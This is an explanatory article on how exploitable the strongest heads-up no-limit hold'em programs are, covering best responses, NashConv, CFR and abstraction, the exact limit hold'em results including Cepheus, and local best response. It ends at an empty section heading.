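# How exploitable are the strongest no-limit hold'em programs?

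## Hold'em, equilibrium play and the meaning of exploitability

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game in which each player holds private cards and may bet any number of chips. Computer scientists use it to study decisions under imperfect information, where the players cannot see everything that affects the outcome. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, a tournament between research programs, added a no-limit event in 2007, and about ten years later programs were beating professionals. A win over a professional shows how a program fares against that person. Exploitability, a stricter measure, is the average amount per hand that a program would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. It is zero only if no opponent can beat the program on average.

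### The rules and the size of the game

Before the deal, the player in the dealer position puts a small blind into the pot, and the other player puts in a big blind twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first betting round (the pre-flop) begins. Three public cards come face up for the second round (the flop), a fourth for the third round (the turn) and a fifth for the last (the river). The dealer acts first before the flop and second in every later round.

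On their turn, a player can fold, which gives up the pot; call, which matches the opponent's bet; or raise, which matches the bet and adds more. Calling when there is no bet to match is known as checking. In the no-limit game, a raise can be any whole number of chips the player still has, as long as it is no smaller than the big blind or the last wager of the round. Betting everything is called going all-in. If nobody folds, both players show their cards after the river, and the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot.

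*Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, the appendix on a program that played 33 professionals in late 2016, gives the stakes that the competition and much of the research use. The big blind is 100 chips, and each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Because the stacks reset after each hand, every hand is an independent sample of the same game. The players swap the dealer position after each hand. Researchers record results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h, or mbb/g for "per game"). Poker players use big blinds per hundred hands, one of which equals 10 mbb/h. By a common rule of thumb, a professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/h.

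*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the decision points in the competition's game exactly. A decision point, or information set, groups all the situations that look identical to the player about to act because they differ only in the opponent's cards. The game has 6.4 × 10^161 of them, or 2.8 × 10^160 after merging hands that differ only in which suit is which. Limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has 3.2 × 10^14, or 1.4 × 10^13 after the same merging.

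Much of that gap comes from how finely players can size their bets. In 2009 the competition used blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, and that game has 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. In 2010 the blinds went up to $50 and $100 and the stacks to $20,000. Stacks were still 200 big blinds and bets were still in whole dollars, but the number of decision points grew by a factor of more than 10^113. A player gains little from these extra options; Johanson doubted that telling a $101 bet from a $99 bet would help much with a $20,000 stack. So the figure of 10^160 probably exaggerates how hard it is to play well, but it does determine how much computation is needed for any method that has to visit every decision point.

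### Strategies, ranges and best responses

A strategy gives the probability $\sigma(s,h,a)$ of taking each legal action $a$ in every public state $s$ (the public cards and all the betting so far) with every private hand $h$. Good strategies mix their actions, since a player who bets only with strong hands tells the opponent when to fold.

Anyone who knows a player's strategy can reason backwards from actions to cards. The player's range is the probability distribution over the private hands that the player may hold, given the play so far. There are 1,326 two-card hands in a full deck, and 1,225 remain possible for the opponent once a player has looked at two cards. At the start all 1,225 are equally likely. After the opponent takes action $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new range:

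$$\pi'(h) = \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

Suppose a strategy always raises with the strongest 245 of those hands and raises a quarter of the time with the other 980. The strong hands make up 20 per cent of the range before a raise and half of it afterwards, because on average 245 of the other hands would also have raised. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, point out that this calculation is exact and needs no simplification of the cards. All the exploiters that researchers have built for the game use it in some form.

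A best response is the strategy that wins the most against one fixed opposing strategy. Write $u_i$ for the average winnings of the player in seat $i$, and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the other player's strategy. The best response from seat $i$ is then

$$b_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})$$

A best responder does not need to mix actions. The opposing strategy is fixed, so at each decision point the responder can take the action with the highest average return.

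A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. In such games, an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least a certain amount, the value of the game for that seat, against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, and nobody can win against it on average. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, yet still breaks even on average against the equilibrium player. This is one reason why match results are a poor guide to exploitability.

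### Exploitability, and why the value cancels

For one seat, exploitability is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its best response. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a doctoral thesis on poker programs, writes this as

$$\varepsilon_i(\sigma_i) = v_i - u_i(\sigma_i, b_{-i}(\sigma_i))$$

Nobody knows the value of $v_1$ in this formula for no-limit hold'em. The two seats are not equal, since one player pays the larger blind and the other acts last in most rounds, and computing $v_1$ would be as hard as solving the game.

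Alternating seats removes the difficulty. The game is zero-sum, so $v_2 = -v_1$, and a player who spends one hand in each seat has a combined value of zero. A program consists of two strategies, $\sigma_1$ for the first seat and $\sigma_2$ for the second. Adding the two seats' exploitabilities makes $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel, and the program's loss in each seat is the responder's gain, which leaves

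$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \frac{u_2(\sigma_1, b_2(\sigma_1)) + u_1(b_1(\sigma_2), \sigma_2)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the best responder's average winnings per hand when the players alternate seats. So if a best responder would win 300 mbb/h from a program, the program's exploitability is 300 mbb/h, and we don't need to know the equilibrium to determine this.

The best responder in this definition knows the program's whole strategy in advance and has unlimited computing power. Real opponents have neither, and would normally win much less. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and is therefore as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

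### Two strategies with known answers

The simplest benchmark is a player who folds whenever they face a bet. This player loses 1,000 mbb per hand in the big blind and 500 in the small blind, so their exploitability is the average, 750 mbb/h. A program that loses more than this to some opponent would have done better against that opponent by folding every hand.

Even against always-fold, the responder has to bet to win the full 750 mbb/h. If the folding player has the big blind and the responder only calls, the folding player checks because there is no bet to fold to, and the hand goes to a showdown that each side wins equally often. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* includes a test in which an exploiter restricted to folding and calling won only 250 mbb/h from always-fold, the average of 500 when always-fold had the small blind and nothing when it had the big blind. Any exploiter that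 falls short of a true best response can understate exploitability in the same way, though less visibly.

Always calling is far worse. Lisý and Bowling work out the best response as follows. The responder checks and calls until all five public cards are out, since waiting costs nothing against a player who never bets or folds. On the river the responder goes all-in with any hand that has a better than even chance of winning, which happens in half of all hands. Those hands run from barely better than average to unbeatable, and against the caller's random cards they win about three quarters of the time. Each all-in therefore earns

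$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \times 200 = 100 \text{ big blinds}$$

and since the responder goes all-in half the time, the average is about 50 big blinds per hand, or 50,000 mbb/h.

The weaker half of the responder's hands changes this only slightly. The responder checks them, and the showdown is for one big blind from each player. These hands win a quarter of the time and lose three quarters, so they lose a quarter of a big blind averaged over all hands, which brings the total to 49.75. This calculation ignores ties and the small effect of cards that both players cannot hold at once. In *Approximate Exploitability*, the conference version of the 2020 paper, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) ran a learned exploiter against always-call. It won 49.7 big blinds per hand, very close to the calculated value.

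In limit hold'em, where the rules cap the bets, Johanson's thesis gives always-call an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/h. In no-limit hold'em with 200-big-blind stacks, the same strategy is more than forty times as exploitable. Exploitability figures from the two games are therefore not directly comparable, even though both are in mbb/h.

### NashConv and the factor of two

Many papers report NashConv, the sum of both players' possible gains from deviating, in place of exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game it is exactly twice as large:

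$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1) + \varepsilon_2(\sigma_2) = 2\,\varepsilon(\sigma)$$

The formulas in *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, divide NashConv by the number of players to get exploitability. Other papers, such as *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), call NashConv itself "exploitability". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing earlier results, warns that original papers may use either quantity, and converts everything to the divided one.

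| Strategy | Exploitability (mbb/h) | NashConv (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold (limit or no-limit) | 750 | 1,500 |
| Always call, limit | 1,163 | about 2,330 |
| Always call, no-limit, 200 big blinds | about 50,000 | about 100,000 |

Both conventions can appear in a single paper. For limit hold'em, Timbers, Bard and colleagues list always-fold at 1,500 and always-call at 2,330, which are NashConv values, but their 49.7 big blinds for always-call in the no-limit game is an ordinary win rate, without the doubling. The 2020 version gives the same always-fold figure as 1.50 big blinds per game and calls the numbers in that table approximate exploitability values. When a paper includes an always-fold row, a value of 750 means the figures are exploitabilities, and a value of 1,500 means they need halving.

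### How the older programs work

The strongest competition programs up to 2016 shared one design, which Johanson's thesis calls abstraction, solving and translation. The solving step uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that first produced poker strategies in 2007.

CFR runs through the game many times with both players using the current strategy. For every action at every decision point, it keeps a running total called regret, which measures how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action instead of following the strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point. On the next pass, the player chooses each action in proportion to its regret and never chooses actions with negative regret. If the totals at some point are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and −5 for folding, the next strategy calls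 three quarters of the time, raises one quarter and never folds. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over all passes approaches a Nash equilibrium.

A standard version of CFR stores two numbers for every action at every decision point, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. By Johanson's count, that takes 523 terabytes for limit hold'em and about 10^138 yottabytes (a yottabyte is 10^24 bytes) for the competition's no-limit game, so the designers shrink the game before running CFR.

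Card abstraction treats groups of similar hands as one. Some of this grouping is harmless, since the 1,326 starting hands fall into only 169 types when suits are interchangeable. But even after equivalent suits are merged, there are 2.4 billion distinct combinations of private and public cards on the river. Programs cluster hands by strength and, in earlier rounds, also by their chance of improving. Two hands in one cluster get the same strategy, even where correct play would treat them differently.

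Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. A common minimal set of actions, abbreviated fcpa, is fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in. According to Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, the no-limit game with these four actions has 4.42 × 10^13 decision points. That is close to the size of limit hold'em, so restricting bet sizes alone can achieve nearly all of the reduction from 10^160.

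Translation applies the small game's strategy to the real game. When an opponent bets a size that the small game lacks, the program treats it as one of the sizes that the small game includes. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the opponent bets 60, and the small game has bets of 50 and 100. The program responds as if the bet were 50. If it calls, the real pot is 220 chips, but the program is using a strategy for a pot of 200, and the error carries into later rounds. Some programs choose at random between the two neighbouring sizes, which makes the mapping harder to predict, but the strategy is still not right for a bet of 60.

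CFR's guarantees in this design apply only to the small game. Lisý and Bowling judged that recent competition programs had generally converged well within their own abstractions, so the programs' remaining weaknesses come mostly from grouping different hands together and leaving out bet sizes. No theorem limits the size of those weaknesses in the real game or ensures that a finer abstraction reduces them. Measuring them requires an opponent who plays by the full rules.

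### Why nobody can compute the full best response

A best response is much easier to compute than an equilibrium because it needs only one pass through the game. The calculation follows every sequence of public cards and bets to its end, keeping track of the program's range. At each ending, it works out how much each of the responder's possible hands would win against that range. It then works backwards, choosing the best action at each of the responder's decisions and adding up the results over the cards and the program's actions. In 2011, Johanson and three colleagues reduced this calculation to 76 processor-days for limit hold'em.

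The competition's no-limit game has about 2 × 10^147 times as many decision points, even with the suits merged. Johanson counted them in less than two days on a computer. The legal actions depend only on the chips remaining, the bet to face and whether a check is possible, so a counting program can lump together all the betting histories that agree on those facts in a given round, and about 400 million counters are enough. A best-response calculation cannot in general do this, because two histories that leave the same chips in front of the players can imply quite different ranges, and the program being tested may play differently after each.

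Exploitability is even harder to compute for newer programs. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) describes a self-play method that keeps its strategy in a neural network. The paper explains that computing NashConv would require querying the network at every information state, which becomes infeasible as the game grows. For a program that works out its strategy during play, each query is itself a substantial computation.

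One way around this is to restrict the opponent. In a game with 100-big-blind stacks, Lisý and Bowling computed a full best response to a program that merged no cards and knew only the four fcpa actions. They found the program exploitable for 90 mbb/h by opponents limited to the same four actions. That figure doesn't include what an opponent could gain from other bets, such as one of twice the pot.

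The other way is to accept a weaker opponent who plays the real game. By definition no counter-strategy $\tau$ can win more than the best response, so over alternating seats

$$\text{average winnings of } \tau \text{ against } \sigma \;\le\; \varepsilon(\sigma)$$

Whatever an actual exploiter wins is therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound can be very loose, as with the 250 mbb/h from always-fold. An exploiter that loses gives no useful bound, because exploitability is never negative anyway. Researchers still test new programs this way. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (September 2026) evaluated its no-limit program in matches against the competition program Slumbot and with local best response, an exploiter that looks one action ahead. The local best response test took about 12 processor-hours for each saved version of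 the strategy.

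## Exact worst-case calculations in limit hold'em and small no-limit games

In a small enough game, researchers can compute exploitability exactly instead of finding only a lower bound. This became possible for limit hold'em in 2011. Competition programs that had beaten each other by a few mbb/h differed by hundreds of mbb/h in the worst case. The same calculations showed that a more detailed model of the game, or more training on it, can produce a more exploitable strategy. This matters for no-limit programs because their designers used the same methods and could not check their results this way.

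### A full best response in limit hold'em

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, counting both players' cards, so a computer that examined three billion states a second would need ten years for a single pass through the game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut this to 76 processor-days, without approximation, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011).

The largest saving comes from the program's inability to see the responder's cards. The ordinary method looks up the program's strategy separately for each hand the responder could hold, although the result is always the same. Johanson and colleagues stepped through only the public states, tracking the program's whole range and calculating values for all the responder's hands together, so that one look-up replaced up to 1,326. They estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

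They also sped up the showdowns. On the river each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million steps. If the hands are sorted by strength, one pass is enough, because each step up the list changes the chance of winning only by the hands just passed. The players cannot hold the same card, so the method subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards. It then adds back the one hand that contains both, because that hand was subtracted twice. The results are identical to those of the full comparison, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster.

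Merging equivalent suits makes the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller, but this is valid only if the program plays equivalent suits the same way. The smaller tree splits at the flop into 24,570 independent problems, one for each combination of 7 pre-flop betting sequences, 1,755 distinct flops and 2 seats. Each problem takes about four and a half minutes, so 72 processors can solve them all in just over a day.

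### Competition rank and exploitability

Several designers let Johanson and colleagues test the programs they had entered in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper had won the main limit event, an elimination tournament, and PULPO had won the bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against the whole field.

| 2010 program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
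|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The winner of the main event beat Hyperborean.IRO by 3 mbb/h but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven programs, was the only one that did not aim for an equilibrium. It never mixed its actions, and it accepted being more exploitable in order to win more from weak opponents. Even the lowest exploitability, 135 mbb/h, was more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win, although Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win that much without knowing the program's full strategy.

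Johanson repeated the test on four entries from 2012. This time the least exploitable program, Eric Jackson's Slumbot (91 mbb/h), also won both events. Hyperborean.IRO lost to it by only 4 mbb/h and was exploitable for 106 mbb/h. ZBot lost slightly more to Slumbot than Littlerock did (21 against 18 mbb/h) but was less exploitable (249 against 324 mbb/h).

### Polaris

Polaris, a limit program from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost to the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in 2007. In July 2008 it played a team of limit specialists in six matches of 500 hands, two online and four in Las Vegas. These were duplicate matches, in which two professionals played separate copies of Polaris in different rooms and each received the cards that Polaris held in the other room. Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one.

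Duplicate play removes much of the luck but not all of it. The University of Alberta's day-by-day record, *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* (2008), reports that Mark Newhouse finished one session more than $250,000 ahead while his teammate IJay Palansky lost $307,000, which gave the match to Polaris. To win a match, a side needed a combined lead across the two rooms of 25 big blinds, or 25 mbb/h. Johanson estimates that duplicate results between strong players have a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb, which gives a standard error of about 80 mbb/h over 500 deals. None of the six results was statistically significant individually.

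Johanson later reanalysed the hands with a method that uses Polaris's known strategy to filter out more of the luck. One online match could not be analysed because a technical error had destroyed the record of which strategy Polaris was using. Polaris won three of the other five matches at 95 per cent confidence and had no statistically significant losses.

Polaris, the program that earned this victory, switched between five fixed strategies during a match. Johanson and colleagues found that each was exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/h. An opponent who knew which one was in use could have won about a third as much as from a player who folds every hand. Nobody has published a figure for Polaris as a whole, including its rule for switching.

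### Finer abstractions and worse strategies

Before 2011, designers assumed that solving a larger simplified version of poker would bring them closer to equilibrium in the full game. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve exactly. Its deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. After a round of betting, one public card is dealt and a second round follows. A player whose card pairs the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

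Waugh and colleagues solved many abstractions of the limit version and computed how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet. In one abstraction, both players could distinguish all three private cards but knew only whether the public card made a pair. The resulting strategy was exploitable for 359.9. Merging the jack and the queen as well lowered exploitability to 272.2. An abstract game can have several equilibria, and the solver might have found a poor one, so Waugh and colleagues also searched for the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer abstraction. It was still exploitable for 357.7.

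A game with two rows and four columns shows how this can happen. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the amount in that entry.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player picks B with probability $p$, their expected payoffs against the four columns are $7$, $2+8p$, $8-3p$ and $6p$. The highest expected payoff they can guarantee is 5.33, at $p = 8/9$, where columns c and d give the same payoff.

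Suppose a designer leaves out columns c and d. Any $p$ of at least 5/8 then guarantees 7 in the small game, so its equilibria include the correct strategy. The worst of them, $p = 5/8$, earns 3.75 against d in the full game. Putting c back makes the small game more accurate, but its only equilibrium is then $p = 6/11$, where b and c give the same payoff. That strategy earns 3.27 against d, less than any equilibrium of the cruder game. B does badly against c, so the row player shifts towards A, which does badly against the missing column d.

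Waugh and colleagues proved that refinement is safe in one case, when the opponent in the small game has every option of the real one. The solved strategy $\sigma_1$ then satisfies

$$v_1 - \varepsilon_1(\sigma_1) = \max_{\sigma_1' \in S}\ \min_{\sigma_2}\ u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2)$$

where $S$ is the set of strategies that the player's own abstraction allows and $\sigma_2$ ranges over all the opponent's strategies in the real game. A finer abstraction enlarges $S$, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The difficulty is the cost, since solving a game with one unrestricted player is usually infeasible.

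Johanson and colleagues then looked for the pathology in limit hold'em. They made each of four ways of grouping cards progressively finer, and exploitability fell every time, though by less and less. So the pathology seems to be uncommon for the card groupings that limit programs used. These tests involved no choice of bet sizes, so they don't show how adding a bet size affects exploitability in no-limit programs.

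### Too much training in the small game

Johanson and colleagues took strategies from successive stages of CFR training in two equal-sized abstractions and computed how exploitable each was in real limit hold'em. Exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, while exploitability within the abstractions kept falling, a pattern they describe as a form of overfitting.

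The matrix game suggests why exploitability can rise as training continues. A weakness that no opponent in the small game can attack is not penalized in training, so CFR will accept it in exchange for any small gain elsewhere. In limit hold'em a designer can measure the rise and stop training early, but in no-limit hold'em nobody can compute the exploitability curve that would show when to stop.

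The CFR-BR algorithm shows how much a strategy can improve within the same abstraction. It confines one player to the abstraction, as usual, while the other plays a best response in the real game, so training accounts for every weakness in the first player's strategy. That strategy approaches the least exploitable one the abstraction can express. The exploitabilities below, in mbb/h, come from Johanson's thesis and *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

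| Small game | Trained by CFR | Trained by CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million decision points, 10 card groups per round, earlier groups remembered | 288.9 | 89.6 |
| 57 million decision points, 9,000 card groups per round, earlier groups forgotten | 282.4 | 64.8 |
| 5.8 billion decision points (Hyperborean 2011) | 106.0 | 37.1 |

Roughly two thirds or more of the exploitability in each row therefore came from solving for the wrong opponent, and the rest came from merging hands.

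Polaris's designers made some of its strategies more aggressive by solving games with altered payoffs, such as a 7 per cent bonus for the winner of each hand. The strategy with this bonus was exploitable for 227 mbb/h, against 235 for the unaltered strategy from the same abstraction, although a solution to an altered game would be expected to be more exploitable in the real one. In a later test with a smaller abstraction, a 4 per cent bonus lowered exploitability from 267.2 to 261.2 mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may mask some of the errors that abstraction causes, but they did not establish this.

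### Cepheus

In 2012 Johanson and his colleagues tried to reach a practically perfect strategy with CFR-BR. They kept every distinct hand separate until the river, and merged the river hands into about two million groups. The run used two terabytes of memory and reached an exploitability of 26.6 mbb/h. They concluded that no abstraction small enough for them to compute would get down to 1 mbb/h.

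Their next program, Cepheus, used no abstraction. Bowling and colleagues computed its strategy with CFR+, a variant of CFR devised by Oskari Tammelin, and published it in January 2015. CFR+ goes through the entire game on every pass, where most versions of CFR sample parts of it, and it never lets a regret total fall below zero. In ordinary CFR, an action with a total of −500 must gain 500 before the player tries it again. In CFR+, the total would be zero, so the player returns to the action as soon as it proves useful.

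To save memory, the computation compressed its stored numbers by about thirteen to one and kept them on disk, where they took up 10.9 terabytes. It ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each and made 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, about 900 core-years of work. The accelerated best-response method then gave an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h.

Bowling and colleagues had fixed their target by imagining a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always makes the best response. A single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. At the usual 95 per cent level, this person's winnings would reveal a flaw only if the exploitability were above roughly

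$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds}$$

or about 1 mbb/h. Below that, even a lifetime of perfect exploitation has at least a one in twenty chance of ending in a loss. They call a game in this condition "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy secures the value of the game from the first deal, and promises nothing about how best to punish an opponent's mistakes.

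The calculation also bounded the value of each seat. As dealer, Cepheus earns at least 87.7 mbb/h on average against any opponent, and no dealer can average more than 89.7 mbb/h against Cepheus, so the dealer's value lies between the two. The difference, about 2 mbb/h, is Cepheus's NashConv.

Bowling and colleagues had a nearly perfect opponent, so they could compare each older Alberta program's exploitability with how much it lost to that opponent over two million hands.

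| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The designers of the 2009 program solved a very fine abstraction in separate fragments, a method that does not guarantee anything about the whole strategy. The program did better against Cepheus than any before it, but it was by far the most exploitable in the table. The 2011 program and the CFR-BR strategy lost to Cepheus at rates too close to tell apart, although one was almost three times as exploitable as the other.

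### Exact figures for no-limit play

The accelerated method reduces the computation needed to handle the cards but not the number of betting sequences, so exact no-limit figures exist only for games with few cards, few bet sizes or little of the hand left to play.

Waugh and colleagues also solved a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em in which each player starts with 12 chips and can choose among 12 bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in. In the solved game, they limited either both players to the same short list of bets, as in the usual design, or only the player under test. They used translation for any bet outside the list. The results are again for the first player, in thousandths of a chip per hand.

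| Bets allowed | Both players restricted | Only the tested player restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255.4 | 0.4 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 | 2.8 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to a game in which all-in was the only bet increased exploitability by more than half. The resulting action set, fcpa (fold, call, pot, all-in), was the most exploitable of the five. Nearly all of the weakness came from poor responses to the missing bet sizes. A player who could only bet all-in, but had trained against every bet size, was exploitable for 5.7. Stacks were only 12 antes deep, so this does not show that one bet size would be enough with stacks of 200 big blinds.

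With the full deck, exact calculation becomes practical late in the hand. On the river no cards are left to come, and if the players are limited to a few bet sizes, a computer can solve the remaining betting and find the full best response. Researchers use such endgames, including some that the program Libratus faced in play, to compare equilibrium-finding algorithms.

The exact exploitability of an endgame strategy is calculated with the players' ranges at the start of the endgame held fixed. Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors has secretly chosen at random, and the analysis covers only the other player's reply. Every reply breaks even, so "always rock" has an exploitability of zero in this endgame. In the whole game, the first player can switch to paper and win every time. A poker program that re-solves the end of a hand with fixed ranges can become highly exploitable in the same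 way, even if it solves each endgame exactly.

Commercial solvers, which poker players use to study particular situations, report this conditional kind of accuracy. The user enters the public cards, a range for each player, the pot, the stacks and a list of bet sizes. The solver runs until a best response within that game would gain less than some percentage of the pot. With a pot of 20 big blinds, an accuracy of 0.5 per cent is a tenth of a big blind, or 100 mbb each time the situation arises. This figure is not comparable with exploitability in mbb/h, which is averaged over every deal and every line of betting.

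The percentage also doesn't account for bets outside the list, and a simplified river hand shows how much this can matter. The bettor holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and the caller holds a hand that beats only the worthless one. If the only bet on the list is the size of the pot, the equilibrium caller calls half the time, and the bettor earns three quarters of the pot on average. A solver would report an exploitability of zero for these strategies.

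Now let the bettor bet twice the pot, and let the caller treat this as a pot-sized bet and call half the time. The bettor makes the large bet only with the unbeatable hand and gives up with the other. The average winnings, as a fraction of the pot, are

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1\right) = 1$$

The caller should call the larger bet a third of the time, which limits the bettor to 5/6 of the pot. The caller's strategy, though optimal in the solver's version of the game, therefore loses a sixth of the pot more than it should, or more than 3 big blinds when the pot is 20 big blinds. Full-scale programs have the same problem. Lisý and Bowling's four-action program lost far more to an exploiter that could choose other bet sizes than it could lose to any opponent limited to the program's own sizes.

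## Local best response and the programs of the annual computer poker competition

The exploiter in that test was local best response (LBR), which Lisý and Bowling designed for games too large for a full best response. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can look up. It works out exactly how likely the program is to hold each hand, but plans only one action ahead. In 2016 it won more than three big blinds per hand from each of four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. That year's best entrants had beaten one another by only hundredths of a big blind per hand.

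### How LBR chooses an action

LBR starts each hand with a range for the program in which all 1,225 possible hands are equally likely. After each of the program's actions, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule, using the program's action probabilities, as in the first section.

On its own turn, LBR first estimates its chance $w$ of winning at showdown. It deals out every possible set of remaining public cards and averages how often its hand would beat the program's range. Let $P$ be the chips in the pot and $c$ the amount that LBR must add to call, which is zero if it can check. LBR counts folding as worth nothing, since the chips it has already bet are gone. Calling or checking is then worth

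$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)\,c$$

To score a bet or raise of $a$ chips beyond the call, LBR looks up how often the program would fold each of its hands in reply, and weights these probabilities by the range to get a total folding probability $f$. It then takes the folding hands out of the range and calculates its winning chance again, as $w'$, against the hands that remain. The value of the bet is

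$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,\right]$$

LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero. Both formulas assume that the program will only fold or call and that neither player bets again before the showdown.

Suppose there are 10 big blinds in the pot, LBR has nothing to call, and its hand has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Checking is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ big blinds. Now suppose a pot-sized bet would make the program fold 60 per cent of its range, leaving LBR a 20 per cent chance against the rest. The bet is worth

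$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4\,(0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 10) = 6 - 1.6 = 4.4$$

so LBR bets. If the program would fold only half its range, the same bet is worth $5 - 2 = 3$, and LBR checks. The two choices are equal when the program folds four times in seven, or about 57 per cent. A human player would have to guess which side of that line the opponent is on, but LBR reads the answer from the program's strategy.

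The term $c$ matters when the program has bet first. If the program bets 10 big blinds into a pot of 10, then $P$ is 20 and $c$ is 10. If LBR has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a call is worth $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 10 = 2$ big blinds. Below a one-in-three chance, a call has negative value, so LBR folds unless a raise scores better.

### Why LBR's winnings are a lower bound

The values in these formulas are rough, but they only decide which action LBR takes. The estimate of exploitability is the average number of chips LBR wins over many hands, in which the program can raise, bluff and bet again. LBR plays legal poker, so this average cannot exceed the program's exploitability. If LBR's assumptions are wrong, it plays worse and the estimate comes out lower. A version that looked further ahead or used a better guess about the rest of the hand also could not overestimate exploitability.

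LBR may use the program's strategy, but the bound is valid only if LBR does not use the program's cards or random choices. For programs that translate unfamiliar bets at random, Lisý and Bowling estimated the action probabilities by querying the program several times in the same position. They then drew a fresh sample for the action it actually took, so that action gave LBR no extra information about the random choice behind it.

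The winnings also depend partly on luck, so each figure comes with a 95 per cent confidence interval. Lisý and Bowling reduced the effect of luck by playing duplicate hands and by averaging the result of each line of play over all the hands the program might have held. Together these methods narrowed the intervals by about 20 per cent for the same number of hands.

LBR needs the program's strategy for every possible hand after every bet that LBR evaluates. If the program computes this for one hand at a time, a test with 56 bet sizes can take up to about 74,000 times as much computation as playing the match. The figure is about 57 times for a program that works out the end of a hand for all its possible cards at once. On the cluster that Lisý and Bowling used, a batch of 1,000 hands took less than half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with all 56 bets.

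The test also depends on the designer's cooperation, because LBR needs probabilities for hands that the program does not hold. Eric Jackson, who wrote Slumbot, and Tim Reiff, who wrote Act1, supplied their programs and built the interface that LBR needed. Anyone who can only play against a program cannot run the test in this form.

### Results against simple strategies

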